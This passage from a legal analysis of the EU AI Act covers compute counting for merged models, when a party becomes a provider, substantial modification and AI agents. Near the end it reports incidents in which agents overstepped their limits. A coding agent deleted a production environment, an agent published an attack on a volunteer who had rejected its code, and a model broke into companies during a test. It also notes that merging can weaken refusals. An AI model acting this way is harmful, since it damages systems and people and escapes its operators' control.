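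Another method, *task arithmetic*, is for fine-tunes of a shared base model. Subtracting the base's weights from a fine-tune's weights gives the change that the fine-tuning made. Task arithmetic adds several of these changes to the base:

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the base, θᵢ is the i-th fine-tune, and λᵢ sets how much of that fine-tune's change from the base to add. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.53 after fine-tuning on legal texts and 0.48 after fine-tuning on medical texts. The changes are +0.03 and −0.02, so the merged weight is 0.51 if both λs are 1. If both are ½, it is 0.505, the average of the two fine-tunes. Whenever the λs add to 1, the base cancels out of the formula. A negative λ subtracts a change, which can remove a skill or habit that fine-tuning had added.

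The two fine-tunes in this example change the weight in opposite directions. A method called TIES keeps only the largest changes in each layer, finds the dominant direction for each weight, and drops changes in the opposite direction.

Averaging two models takes three operations per weight (two multiplications and an addition), or about 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP for models with 70 billion parameters. Training takes six operations per weight for every token, so the merge takes half as much computation as training one of these models on a single token.

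### When it works and how common it is

Merging works best with fine-tunes of the same base model. Two networks trained separately may store the same skill in different weights, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated weights. Someone would first have to match up their neurons.

Merging usually brings only small gains, even when the models share a base. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and collected 12 public fine-tunes of each. They merged random selections of these fine-tunes with six methods and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, and its average gain was generally less than 1%. The fine-tunes had overlapping and sometimes conflicting aims. In earlier work that Hitit and colleagues cite, merged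 models kept much of each parent model's skill in its own field but did not surpass it.

Merging models of different sizes is harder but possible. Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, padded the smaller of two models, mostly with zeros, until its weights had the same shape as the larger one's, and then averaged them. In one test, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 70.4% and 74.2% on average, and the best merge scored 75.3%. Fan and colleagues picked that merge from several mixtures by benchmark score, so its score is probably a little inflated. One model supplied at least 96% of each of these mixtures, and the performance of more equal mixtures often collapsed. All the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, so models from different developers may merge less well.

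Documented merges are a small share of public models. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected metadata on 2,556,240 models from the repository Hugging Face, up to 3 February 2026. They could place 685,139 of these in a network of parents and descendants, including 14,455 merges (2.1%) and 243,502 fine-tunes. The true number could be higher, because many uploaders do not name their models' parents. It could also be lower, because the label covers some models that join different components without averaging anything. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, counts as a merge because it combines an image model from Google with a language model from Alibaba.

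Merged models can reach many users. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) reports that merged language models are often more popular than the models they were made from.

### Adding up the compute

Before the European Commission published its guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos noted that the AI Act does not specify whether reusing a model below the systemic-risk threshold counts towards that threshold. The Commission now answers this for reused weights in the annex to the guidelines. When a model is created by merging, averaging or otherwise integrating existing weights, the Commission includes the compute used to train those weights in the cumulative count.

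Suppose two developers each train a 70-billion-parameter model using 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Both models are under the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A third party averages them and publishes the result. The merged model's cumulative compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, although the third party used only 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP to merge them.

An equal mixture of these two models would probably be unable to do anything competently, so it would not be general-purpose. A mixture of 96% and 4% might work, but its count would still be 1.2 × 10^25, because the annex does not reduce the count for small shares.

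The provider of such a merge would have a good chance of rebutting the presumption by showing that the merge performs about as well as its better parent, which is itself under the threshold. The sum accurately measures the computation used to produce the weights but is a poor guide to capabilities. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a merge performs like a model trained from scratch with the combined compute.

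Now suppose the parents are two fine-tunes of a single base. The base took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and each fine-tune took another 10^22. The total depends on whether the base counts once or once for each parent:

| What is merged | Each training run counted once | Base counted for every parent |
|---|---|---|
| Two separately trained models | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Two fine-tunes of one base | 6.02 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
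| Twelve fine-tunes of one base | 6.12 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

The text does not expressly settle this. The European Commission refers to the compute "used to train the combined model weights", which could be read as the sum of the 6.01 × 10^24 FLOP used to train each parent's weights. But the developer trained the base only once, so the total compute used was 6.02 × 10^24 FLOP. This total also fits the Commission's general rule of counting all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, because one run cannot contribute more compute than it used.

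Counting the base model's compute more than once would also produce absurd results. Developers sometimes improve a model by averaging several checkpoints from a single training run. If a developer averaged ten, the model's training compute would appear to increase almost tenfold. The annex mentions weight averaging by name, and the Commission is very unlikely to have intended this result. Developers who merge models can therefore be fairly confident that they should count every training run behind the merged model only once.

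The narrow count, which applies to the 10^23 criterion, is less clear for merges because the annex does not extend the combined-weights rule to it. On a literal reading, a merge has almost no training compute of its own, so it could never meet the criterion. The exception for models that are general despite missing the criterion would still cover most capable merges. If the parents' compute counts, two models trained separately with 6 × 10^22 FLOP each would both miss the criterion, but their merge would meet it.

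### Who is responsible

Somebody who merges models will almost never become a provider under the one-third test. In the first example, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten trillion times the compute used for the merge. Even running 1,000 candidate mixtures on a million tokens each would take only 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/14,000 of the threshold.

In the first example, the merged model could therefore be presumed to have systemic risk but have no provider. The two original developers released only their own models, which are under the threshold. There are three ways to avoid this result, and the guidelines do not specify which to use.

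One argument is that the second model's training counts as part of the modification. If the third party modified the first model by adding the second one's weights, the modification took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the threshold. The weakness of this argument is that the combined-weights rule is part of the cumulative count, which the one-third test uses only if the original model poses systemic risk, and neither parent model does.

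The Commission could instead apply its broader standard of a significant change, and count crossing the systemic-risk threshold as such a change. This standard could also cover a merge with a negative λ that weakens a model's refusals. Such a merge would be dangerous even though it takes no training.

The third possibility is that the merge is a new model rather than a modification. The one-third test refers to "the original model", and this merge has two. The third party would then be a provider under the Act's ordinary definition, because it developed a model and released it under its own name. This reading is persuasive when two separately trained models both contribute substantially. It is much weaker when the merged models are fine-tunes of a shared base, which is the obvious original, or when the mixture is 96% one model.

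Whoever merges models has much less to document if the law treats them as a modifier rather than as the developer of a new model. A modifier's duties cover only the modification. Merging adds no data, so the training summary would be nearly blank, and the documentation could be little more than a list of the parent models and their proportions. The developer of a new model would have to describe the training of both parents, which an outsider usually cannot do.

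The short list would be enough if the parents' documentation were good, but their providers may be exempt from writing any, and small fine-tunes often have no provider under the Act. A parent's documentation may also describe the merge poorly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the metadata and model cards (public descriptions) of 1.86 million models and found that two fine-tunes of the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent.

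### Hobbyists, companies and groups

Someone who develops a new model is a provider only if they supply it in the course of a commercial activity. A free upload to a public repository can count, but the European Commission also refers to its 2022 Blue Guide on EU product rules, under which occasional supply by hobbyists is in principle not commercial. A student who uploads a merge for fun therefore probably has no duties. The answer is less clear if the student sells access to the merge or uses popular merges to advertise a consulting business.

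A company that offers a merged model to customers is clearly acting commercially. If the software firm from the recruiting example merges its CV model with someone else's multilingual fine-tune of the same base model, it probably does not become the provider of a model. It is still the provider of the recruiting assistant, with all the duties that apply to that system.

A developer that merges versions of its own model from one pre-training run still has the same model under the Commission's lifecycle rule. If it merges models from two separate runs, the merged model comes after both, so it could belong to either lifecycle. The developer is the provider either way, but it has to decide which documentation to update.

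For groups, the European Commission gives the example of a collaborative or consortium that has different people or organisations develop a model and then releases it. The provider is usually the coordinator, but may be the group itself. If ten volunteers each fine-tune a model for a joint project and one of them organises the merge, that volunteer could have all the provider's duties if the project is commercial.

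The example does not fit most merges of public models. Someone who downloads three strangers' fine-tunes and averages them has not formed a consortium with their developers, who may not know about the merge. The person who publishes the merge is the only plausible provider, because the Commission regards the developer who uploads a model as its provider, not the company that hosts it.

### The open-source exemption

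The open-source exemption from the documentation duties also spares providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and its weights and information about its architecture and usage must be public. The provider must not monetise the model, and the model must not pose systemic risk.

Many licences that people call open fail the first condition. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use and those that require large companies to obtain a separate licence. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, requires one from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A licence may require credit to the author or the release of modified versions on similar terms. It may also contain proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger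 safety, security or fundamental rights.

The Commission interprets monetisation broadly to include charging for commercial use, offering the model only on a website with paid access or advertisements, and collecting users' personal data for anything except security. Optional paid support is acceptable if the model itself remains freely available. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation.

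A merge can lose the exemption because of one parent's licence. If that licence forbids commercial use and the restriction carries over, the merge fails the first condition, even if every other parent is fully open. A merge can also lose the exemption because of compute. In the first example, both parents could qualify, but their merge would not unless its provider rebutted the presumption of systemic risk.

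### Missing parents and conflicting licences

Applying these rules to a merge requires knowing its ancestors, and public records often do not identify them. Horwitz and colleagues found that over half the models on Hugging Face had no model card and that fewer than 30% named a parent. Some of the rest were trained from scratch, so they have none. But *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the field for naming a parent is optional and that nobody checks it.

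*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest licence study here that reports merges separately. It checked 908,449 Hugging Face models with a declared parent or descendant, using eight rules to detect missing licences and terms that conflicted with an ancestor's. It found at least one problem with 55.46% of the models.

Han and colleagues classified 86.53% of the links between merges and their parents as conflicting, the highest rate they found, compared with 40.93% for fine-tunes. But a link counts as conflicting if either model has any problem, including a missing licence. About 36% of the parents and 62.5% of the merges had no licence listed, so the high rate is better evidence of poor record-keeping than of incompatible licences. Replacing a restrictive licence with a permissive one was less common in merges (3.03% of links) than in fine-tunes (8.05%).

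A missing licence also rules out the AI Act's open-source exemption, so most of these merges would not qualify if their listings are accurate.

Han and colleagues also trace the ancestry of one merge, NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1. Its page lists three parents, but it has 19 ancestors. At least two of them have licences that forbid commercial use, and others derive from Meta's Llama 3. Someone who checked only the three parents could easily miss a restriction several generations back.

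The problem continues when companies build software on these models. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive terms by using a more permissive licence. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) compares the licences of neighbouring components in software built on language models and reports conflicts in 35,726 cases, or 52%. All three studies use automated rules to detect conflicts, and a court might interpret some of the licences differently.

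Researchers can sometimes recover a merge's ancestry from its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that samples weights at the same positions in each model, downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. If a merge is a weighted sum of its parents, its samples are the same weighted sum of their samples. The tool finds the proportions, adding up to 1, that best fit the samples. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated proportions were within 0.011 of the true ones.

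The tool can test only parents for which it has samples, and its reference database covers 37 base models. It rejects merges that change the number of layers, and further fine-tuning after a merge weakens the evidence. But someone who has two undocumented parents can use it to check whether they share a base, and therefore whether to count one large training run or two. This works because fine-tunes of the same base usually have almost identical weights. On a scale where 1 means that the weights point in exactly the same direction, merge parents with a shared base typically score at least 0.99, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003 in one test.

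## Provider, deployer and the party that changes a system

People who fine-tune or merge someone else's model rarely become the provider of a model. Becoming the provider of a high-risk *system* is much easier, because the AI Act's tests for systems do not depend on computation. A company can meet them by putting its logo on a product or changing the product's intended use.

### The two definitions

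Under Article 3(3), any person, company, public authority or other body can be a provider if it develops a system or model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name or trademark. For a system, the provider's own use is enough, even if it never releases the system to others. If the supermarket chain in the recruiting example hired a contractor to build a CV-ranking tool and used it only for its own vacancies, the chain would be both the tool's provider and its deployer.

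Under Article 3(4), a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". This exclusion depends on the activity, not the size of the business, so someone who asks a chatbot to improve their own CV is not a deployer, but a self-employed plumber who has one choose an apprentice from a group of applicants is.

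In the European Commission's online text of Article 3, the exclusion for personal use appears only in the definition of a deployer. Article 25, under which other parties can become providers, also applies to any "other third-party" and does not repeat the exclusion. On a literal reading, a parent who uses a general chatbot to rank babysitters could have changed its purpose to recruitment and become the provider of a high-risk system. Nothing in Article 25 rules out this reading, though authorities are very unlikely to apply the Act this way.

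### Three ways to become the provider

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

| Route | What the party does | Was the system already high-risk? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25(1)(a) | Puts its name or trademark on the system | Yes | The supermarket chain offers the recruiting assistant to its franchisees as its own product |
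| 25(1)(b) | Makes a substantial modification, after which the system is still high-risk | Yes | The chain adds a feature that scores video interviews |
| 25(1)(c) | Changes the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk | No | The chain turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants |

The first route requires no technical change. It is the only one that the parties can adjust by contract, so the chain could put its logo on the assistant and agree that the software firm keeps a provider's duties. The other two routes have no wording that allows this. If the chain modifies the assistant, a contract can oblige the software firm to help or to pay compensation, but the chain is still the provider.

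### What the first provider still owes

Once another party takes over as provider, the first provider is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system". It remains responsible for the copies it sold to everyone else. It must also cooperate with the new provider, and the Omnibus specified that this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

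The list addresses part of a complaint Schnurr (2026) made in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe). Shortly before the amendment took effect, Schnurr asked which documents and what kind of access the first provider should supply. It is still unclear how far trade secrets limit that access.

A first provider can opt out by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, but this opt-out fits only the third route. The recruiting assistant is high-risk from the start, so its maker probably cannot use the opt-out.

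The maker of a general chatbot may still have to assist a customer that uses it in a high-risk system, even if the maker forbids such uses. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, covering the information and assistance the provider needs. Schnurr points out that this paragraph has no opt-out, so it might require assistance that another paragraph lets the maker refuse by forbidding high-risk uses. The opt-out should probably prevail, since it would otherwise achieve very little.

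The paragraph on written agreements exempts open-source tools and components, but expressly not general-purpose models. So the developer in the recruiting example, which only published its weights, apparently needs a written agreement with a software firm it may never have heard of. This fits badly with the open-source exemption in the rules for models, which frees the developer from writing documentation for that same firm. The licence is usually the only contract between them, and open licences normally promise no assistance.

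According to Schnurr, the Act also does not seem to require a modifier to tell the first provider about the change. The new provider must register the system in the EU database, but unless the software firm looks there, it may still believe that it is responsible for the chain's copy.

### Substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Under Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* quotes in full, the system then needs a new assessment, even if only the current deployer continues to use it.

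Whether a customer becomes the provider therefore depends on what the first assessment covered. For recruitment and most other uses in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* sets out. Schnurr observes that this gives providers a strategic choice. If the software firm assesses its assistant only for entry-level shop jobs, a customer that uses it for anything else risks becoming the provider. Assessing the assistant for every job in retail takes more testing, but lets customers do more with it without taking over the firm's duties.

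The concept comes from EU product law, as the European Commission's *Recital 128* confirms. The Commission's Blue Guide on product rules sets three conditions:

- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the changed product available or, where applicable, puts it into service.

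A shop that fits a much more powerful motor to an electric bicycle and resells it would probably meet all three conditions, while a shop that replaces the brake pads has only maintained the bicycle. Software updates can also count as maintenance, as long as they do not affect compliance. Even when a new assessment is necessary, the Blue Guide does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

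The AI Act's wording is broader than the Blue Guide's. The article covers a change that "affects" compliance, which could include an improvement, and the recital covers any change that *may* affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under the recital's wording, moving the recruiting assistant to another operating system could require a new assessment even if every ranking stayed the same. But the article is the binding text, so a provider that can show that nothing relevant changed should not need a new assessment.

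An exception covers systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

A general-purpose system that is not high-risk has never needed a conformity assessment, so a changed version has no earlier assessment to be compared with. Only the third route in Article 25, a change of purpose, can apply. A recruiting tool released before December 2027 may also lack an assessment. "Significant changes in their designs" bring such older systems under the high-risk rules, but the Act does not define that phrase.

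White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists substantial modification among the core concepts that the Act leaves undefined or defines unclearly. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on substantial modification and on Article 25, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* shows no deadline for either. The Commission promised both in its statement *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) dates to early December 2025. A year later, it appears to have published neither. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mention in a footnote that the guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation.

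Technical standards offer little help yet. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. Meanwhile, companies could borrow from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products with a very similar definition. In draft guidance on that law, Schnurr reports, the Commission asked whether an update makes new attacks possible or changes the likelihood or impact of known ones. The Commission has since published the finished guidance, according to its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

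### A recruiting tool that keeps changing

Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool for use in ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that makes recommendations from video recordings of candidates.

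This is very likely a substantial modification, and the retailer becomes the provider. Annex III lists recruitment and the management of existing workers as separate uses, so the purpose has changed, and nobody has validated the model on attendance records or video. The move to promotions would probably have been enough by itself, but the new data might not have been if the vendor's assessment had allowed for it. The video feature could cause a bigger problem, because the Act prohibits most systems that infer people's emotions at work.

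Now suppose the retailer changes only the range of jobs and uses the tool for every vacancy from cashier to finance director. Schnurr considers this ambiguous because recruitment is still the only use. But the definition refers to the purpose the vendor assessed, and under Article 3(12) a purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use". Entry-level shop work is such a context, so hiring a finance director is probably outside it. Hiring a deputy shop manager is harder to classify, and the Act sets no threshold.

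**Routine retraining** is less likely to count as a substantial modification. The HR department regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance between demographic groups. Suppose the vendor planned for this and allowed the shortlisting rates for men and women to differ by up to 5 percentage points. Retraining that widens the gap from 2 points to 4 would be within the plan, but a gap of 7 would exceed it. If the vendor planned for retraining but set no limits, the parties can only argue about how large a shift it had in mind. The exception for systems that continue to learn may not apply, because under Recital 128 it covers systems that adapt automatically, and here a person starts each round of training.

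The gap could also grow one point at a time. An earlier negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, covered "a modification or a series of modifications", but the final Act refers only to "a change". A retailer might therefore argue that no single step was big enough to matter. That argument is weak if the vendor set a limit, because each version is compared with the first assessment, not with the previous version. The update that takes the gap past the limit, from 5 points to 6, is then the substantial modification, however small it is.

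Gradual change is much harder to catch if the vendor set no limit. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would mean more work for companies. Otherwise, Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. That would benefit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project. But requiring a new assessment for every update would also discourage companies from fixing faults.

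Changing the scoring weights probably does not amount to a substantial modification if the retailer stays within the settings that the vendor provides. These weights determine how much each criterion counts towards a candidate's score, and are separate from the model's own weights. Suppose Ana scores 9 for experience and 5 on a test, while Ben scores 6 and 9. If both criteria count equally, Ben wins by 7.5 to 7. If experience counts for 80%, Ana wins by 8.2 to 6.6. The retailer has reversed the ranking without changing the code or the training data. The vendor clearly foresaw that customers would use the settings, but it may have tested only a few combinations. It is unclear whether offering a setting is enough to count as foreseeing its effects.

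**A new underlying model** is a more serious change. If the vendor replaces the tool's general-purpose model with a newer version that significantly affects the tool's accuracy, this is probably a substantial modification unless the vendor planned for it. The vendor remains the provider because it made the change itself, but it has to assess the tool again.

A vendor could try to avoid this by writing in its first assessment that it will use newer models as they come out, since the definition requires only that it foresaw the change. However, the exception for learning systems requires the provider to determine changes in *performance* in advance, and it would be strange to accept less for a complete replacement. It is also uncertain whether a new model that is simply more accurate "affects" compliance. Under the Blue Guide's test it would not, unless it also created a new hazard or a higher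 risk, such as worse results for one group of applicants.

Sometimes the developer updates the model behind an API while the vendor and the retailer change nothing. A literal reading of Article 25 could make the developer the provider of a recruiting tool it does not know exists. Holding the vendor responsible makes more sense, because the vendor chose an API whose model can change and could often have asked for a fixed version.

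### The office assistant

Schnurr's next cases start with a general chatbot that is not high-risk. One customer builds a tool on it that takes a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. This changes the chatbot's purpose, so the customer clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

Another company gives the chatbot to all its employees as an office assistant. The HR department still screens and ranks candidates by hand, but some of its staff have the assistant summarise CVs, and others use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees systematically. If the assistant only summarises CVs occasionally, the company probably remains the deployer of an ordinary system, because the Act exempts preparatory tasks. The comparisons are much closer to a high-risk use. The exemption does not cover profiling, which broadly means the automated evaluation of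 personal characteristics, such as performance at work. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class merely by requiring human involvement.

It is also unclear whether anybody has changed the assistant's purpose. The intended purpose is the one in the provider's documentation and marketing, and a recruiter who pastes in CVs changes neither. The Act has a separate term, *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, for predictable use outside the intended purpose. A sensible threshold for a change of purpose would be a decision by the company, such as telling HR staff to compare all applicants with the assistant or giving them a template for doing so. Otherwise,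 one recruiter acting alone could make the employer a provider. Schnurr also warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers.

The chatbot's vendor may already be responsible. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. The vendor would then be the provider of a high-risk system, and the company with the office assistant would only be its deployer. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's advertisements show the assistant comparing CVs.

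DLA Piper (2026) takes the view that the user defines the purpose of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. This is convincing when a vendor has properly excluded high-risk uses and a customer uses the tool for one anyway. It is less convincing when the vendor has excluded nothing, because Article 3(12) refers to the use the *provider* intends. However, the draft could make almost any general chatbot high-risk if its vendor's marketing is careless, though the final version may be milder.

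Schnurr's university example is easier. Lecturers use the assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the students' answers by hand. The assistant never processes students' work, so it probably does not evaluate anyone, although a wrong sample solution could still lower students' marks.

### The hospital

In the hardest of these cases, a hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before an operation. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and uses A's estimate to adjust its alarms, making them more sensitive for patients at high risk and, to reduce false alarms, less sensitive for everyone else. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds. Each system has passed its own conformity assessment.

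A's vendor then retrains A on more recent patients, following a plan the vendor declared in advance, and A becomes more accurate for elderly people. Suppose the old version estimated an 80-year-old patient's risk of serious complications at 12%, and the hospital counts anything above 10% as high. The new version estimates 8%, which is closer to the truth. System C now treats the patient as low-risk and sounds the alarm at a heart rate of 130 instead of 110. If the patient's heart rate rises to 120, nobody gets a warning. A has improved, but C works worse for this patient because C's vendor validated it on A's old estimates.

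Probably nobody has made a substantial modification. The change to A was planned. C has not changed, and the definition requires a change to a system. One way to avoid this result would be to treat the four systems as one. The draft guidelines do this where the joint outputs of several systems materially influence a decision about an individual, but that passage concerns the uses in Annex III, and these systems are medical devices under Annex I. The passage also deals with classification, not later changes.

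Even if the Commission extended the idea to hospitals, it would have to identify a provider for the combination. The hospital is the obvious candidate because it connected the systems, but it has never assessed them together, so there would again be no first assessment for comparison. The more practical safeguards are elsewhere in the Act. Schnurr points to the written agreements under Article 25(4) and the Article 72 duty to monitor systems after release, including their interactions with other AI systems where relevant. C's vendor should therefore watch for changes in A. But the vendors of A and C may have no contract with each other, so C's vendor might learn of the update only when alarms start to fail.

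### A small change to the model, a large one to the system

The rules for models and systems can give opposite answers about the same change. Suppose the retailer's screening tool runs on the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, and the retailer fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of performance reviews so that the tool can recommend promotions. Fine-tuning on so little data falls far short of the one-third test, so the retailer does not become the provider of a model, but it does become the provider of a high-risk system. The same would be true if it had only rewritten the system prompt for the same purpose.

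A company can also be the provider of a model without being the provider of a high-risk system. This is the case if it retrains an open model with half the compute used to train the original, then sells it as a general writing assistant and properly excludes high-risk uses.

Unlike a company that modifies an ordinary model, the new provider of a high-risk system takes on a provider's duties for the whole system, including the parts it didn't change. The retailer would have to show that its promotion tool meets the requirements on accuracy and data governance. Other companies built the tool and trained the model, so the retailer would depend heavily on their cooperation.

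Companies can easily confuse the rules for models with the rules for systems. Practitioners writing on artificialintelligenceact.eu describe Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets banks and insurers build agents for work such as investment research. After taking legal advice, Unique AI concluded that it was generally a distributor, partly because it does not alter the underlying language model. That is a good reason to think it is not the model's provider. But a distributor passes on somebody else's system, and Unique AI adds chains of prompts, document retrieval and database queries. If it markets the result under its own name, it looks more like the provider of a new system.

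Unique AI's exclusion of high-risk uses probably protects it better. As long as its marketing matches the exclusion, the platform should stay out of the high-risk class, and Unique AI would have few duties as its provider. If a bank used the platform to score individual loan applicants despite the exclusion, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system, even without training a model.

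## AI agents

Unique AI's customers use its platform to build agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers that agents need no legal category of their own because the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them. It says an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission calls these views "only preliminary".

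The words "typically" and "usually" allow exceptions, but these are easy to classify. A warehouse robot that has learned only to sort parcels is an AI system without a general-purpose model. A script that forwards invoices according to hand-written rules is not an AI system, even if its vendor calls it an agent. An agent that runs overnight without a user interface can still be an AI system, because Article 3(1) does not require an interface and the software that connects the model to its tools is a further component.

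### Actions and outputs

Article 3(1) refers to outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", but an agent also acts, for example by deleting a file or paying an invoice. Members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission about this, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave its initial views in 2025. *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the Parliament, then warned that the definition might not cover agents' autonomous actions.

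This worry seems misplaced given how an agent acts. To reject a job applicant, the model generates a short text that names a tool, such as "send email", and gives the recipient and the message. Ordinary software then reads this text and sends the email. The text is content, the choice to send the email is a decision, and the email influences a virtual environment. Even if sending the email were not an output, the text would be, so the agent would still be an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that agents satisfy every element of the definition.

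Virkkunen's later answer is less helpful. In April 2026 she described agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems and added that the transparency rules apply to agents (Bertuzzi, 2026). But a recruiting agent does only one job, so it is probably not a general-purpose system, and the Act attaches hardly any duties to general-purpose systems as such.

An agent built on another company's model involves two separately regulated things, the model and the agent, and often two providers. For the agent, Nannini and colleagues argue that the technical design matters little, because most agents work in much the same way. Its legal position depends on the field in which it operates, the external actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect. They apply this to nine types of agent, including these four:

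| Agent | Typical actions | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Looks up orders, answers questions, issues refunds | Transparency duties; high-risk if it is part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Ranks candidates, books interviews, drafts rejections | High-risk; EU data protection law on automated decisions |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Transparency duties; Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into digital products |
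| Accounting | Reads invoices, triggers payments | Data protection law; high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness |

The duties for a coding agent with full control of a company's servers can therefore be much lighter than those for an agent that only ranks CVs. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. It also describes an agent built with the software OpenClaw that published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. Annex III does not list writing an article about somebody as a use, and if the person running that agent did so as a hobby, they would not be a deployer.

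### Autonomy and systemic risk

An agent's abilities can also affect the legal status of the model inside it. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, and it considers that the model's level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Suppose a model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train but can complete a day's programming work using a command line and a web browser. The Commission could designate it if these abilities matched those of the most advanced models.

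An agent's autonomy comes partly from the model and partly from the system built around it. The ability to plan fifty steps and recover from mistakes comes largely from training. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, was trained to program inside a copy of Cursor's product. Access to a company's payment system comes from whoever builds or installs the agent. If the Commission counted every tool that anyone connected to a model, the model's developer could take on systemic-risk duties because of a customer's decision. It would be fairer to count only the tools that the developer supplies or has trained the model to use, but the Commission has not drawn this distinction.

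Designation places duties on the model's provider, not the agent's provider. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that only model providers have to address misuse, while agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties. Those duties apply only if the agent is high-risk. It is also unclear which agents a model provider should foresee when it assesses its model's risks.

In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had broken into three real companies during a cybersecurity test, using guessed login details and information from the web (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. The AI Office is investigating both of those companies, and lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews).

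Breaking into companies is not a use in Annex III either, so the rules for models matter most. If the version under test came from the same pre-training run as a released model, it is the same model under the Commission's lifecycle rule, and its provider's duties already apply. If it was a new model, the developer could rely on the exclusion for testing before release, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But a developer that meant to confine its agent to a simulation could argue that it never planned a real-world test, even though the agent reached real companies.

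### What a general agent is for

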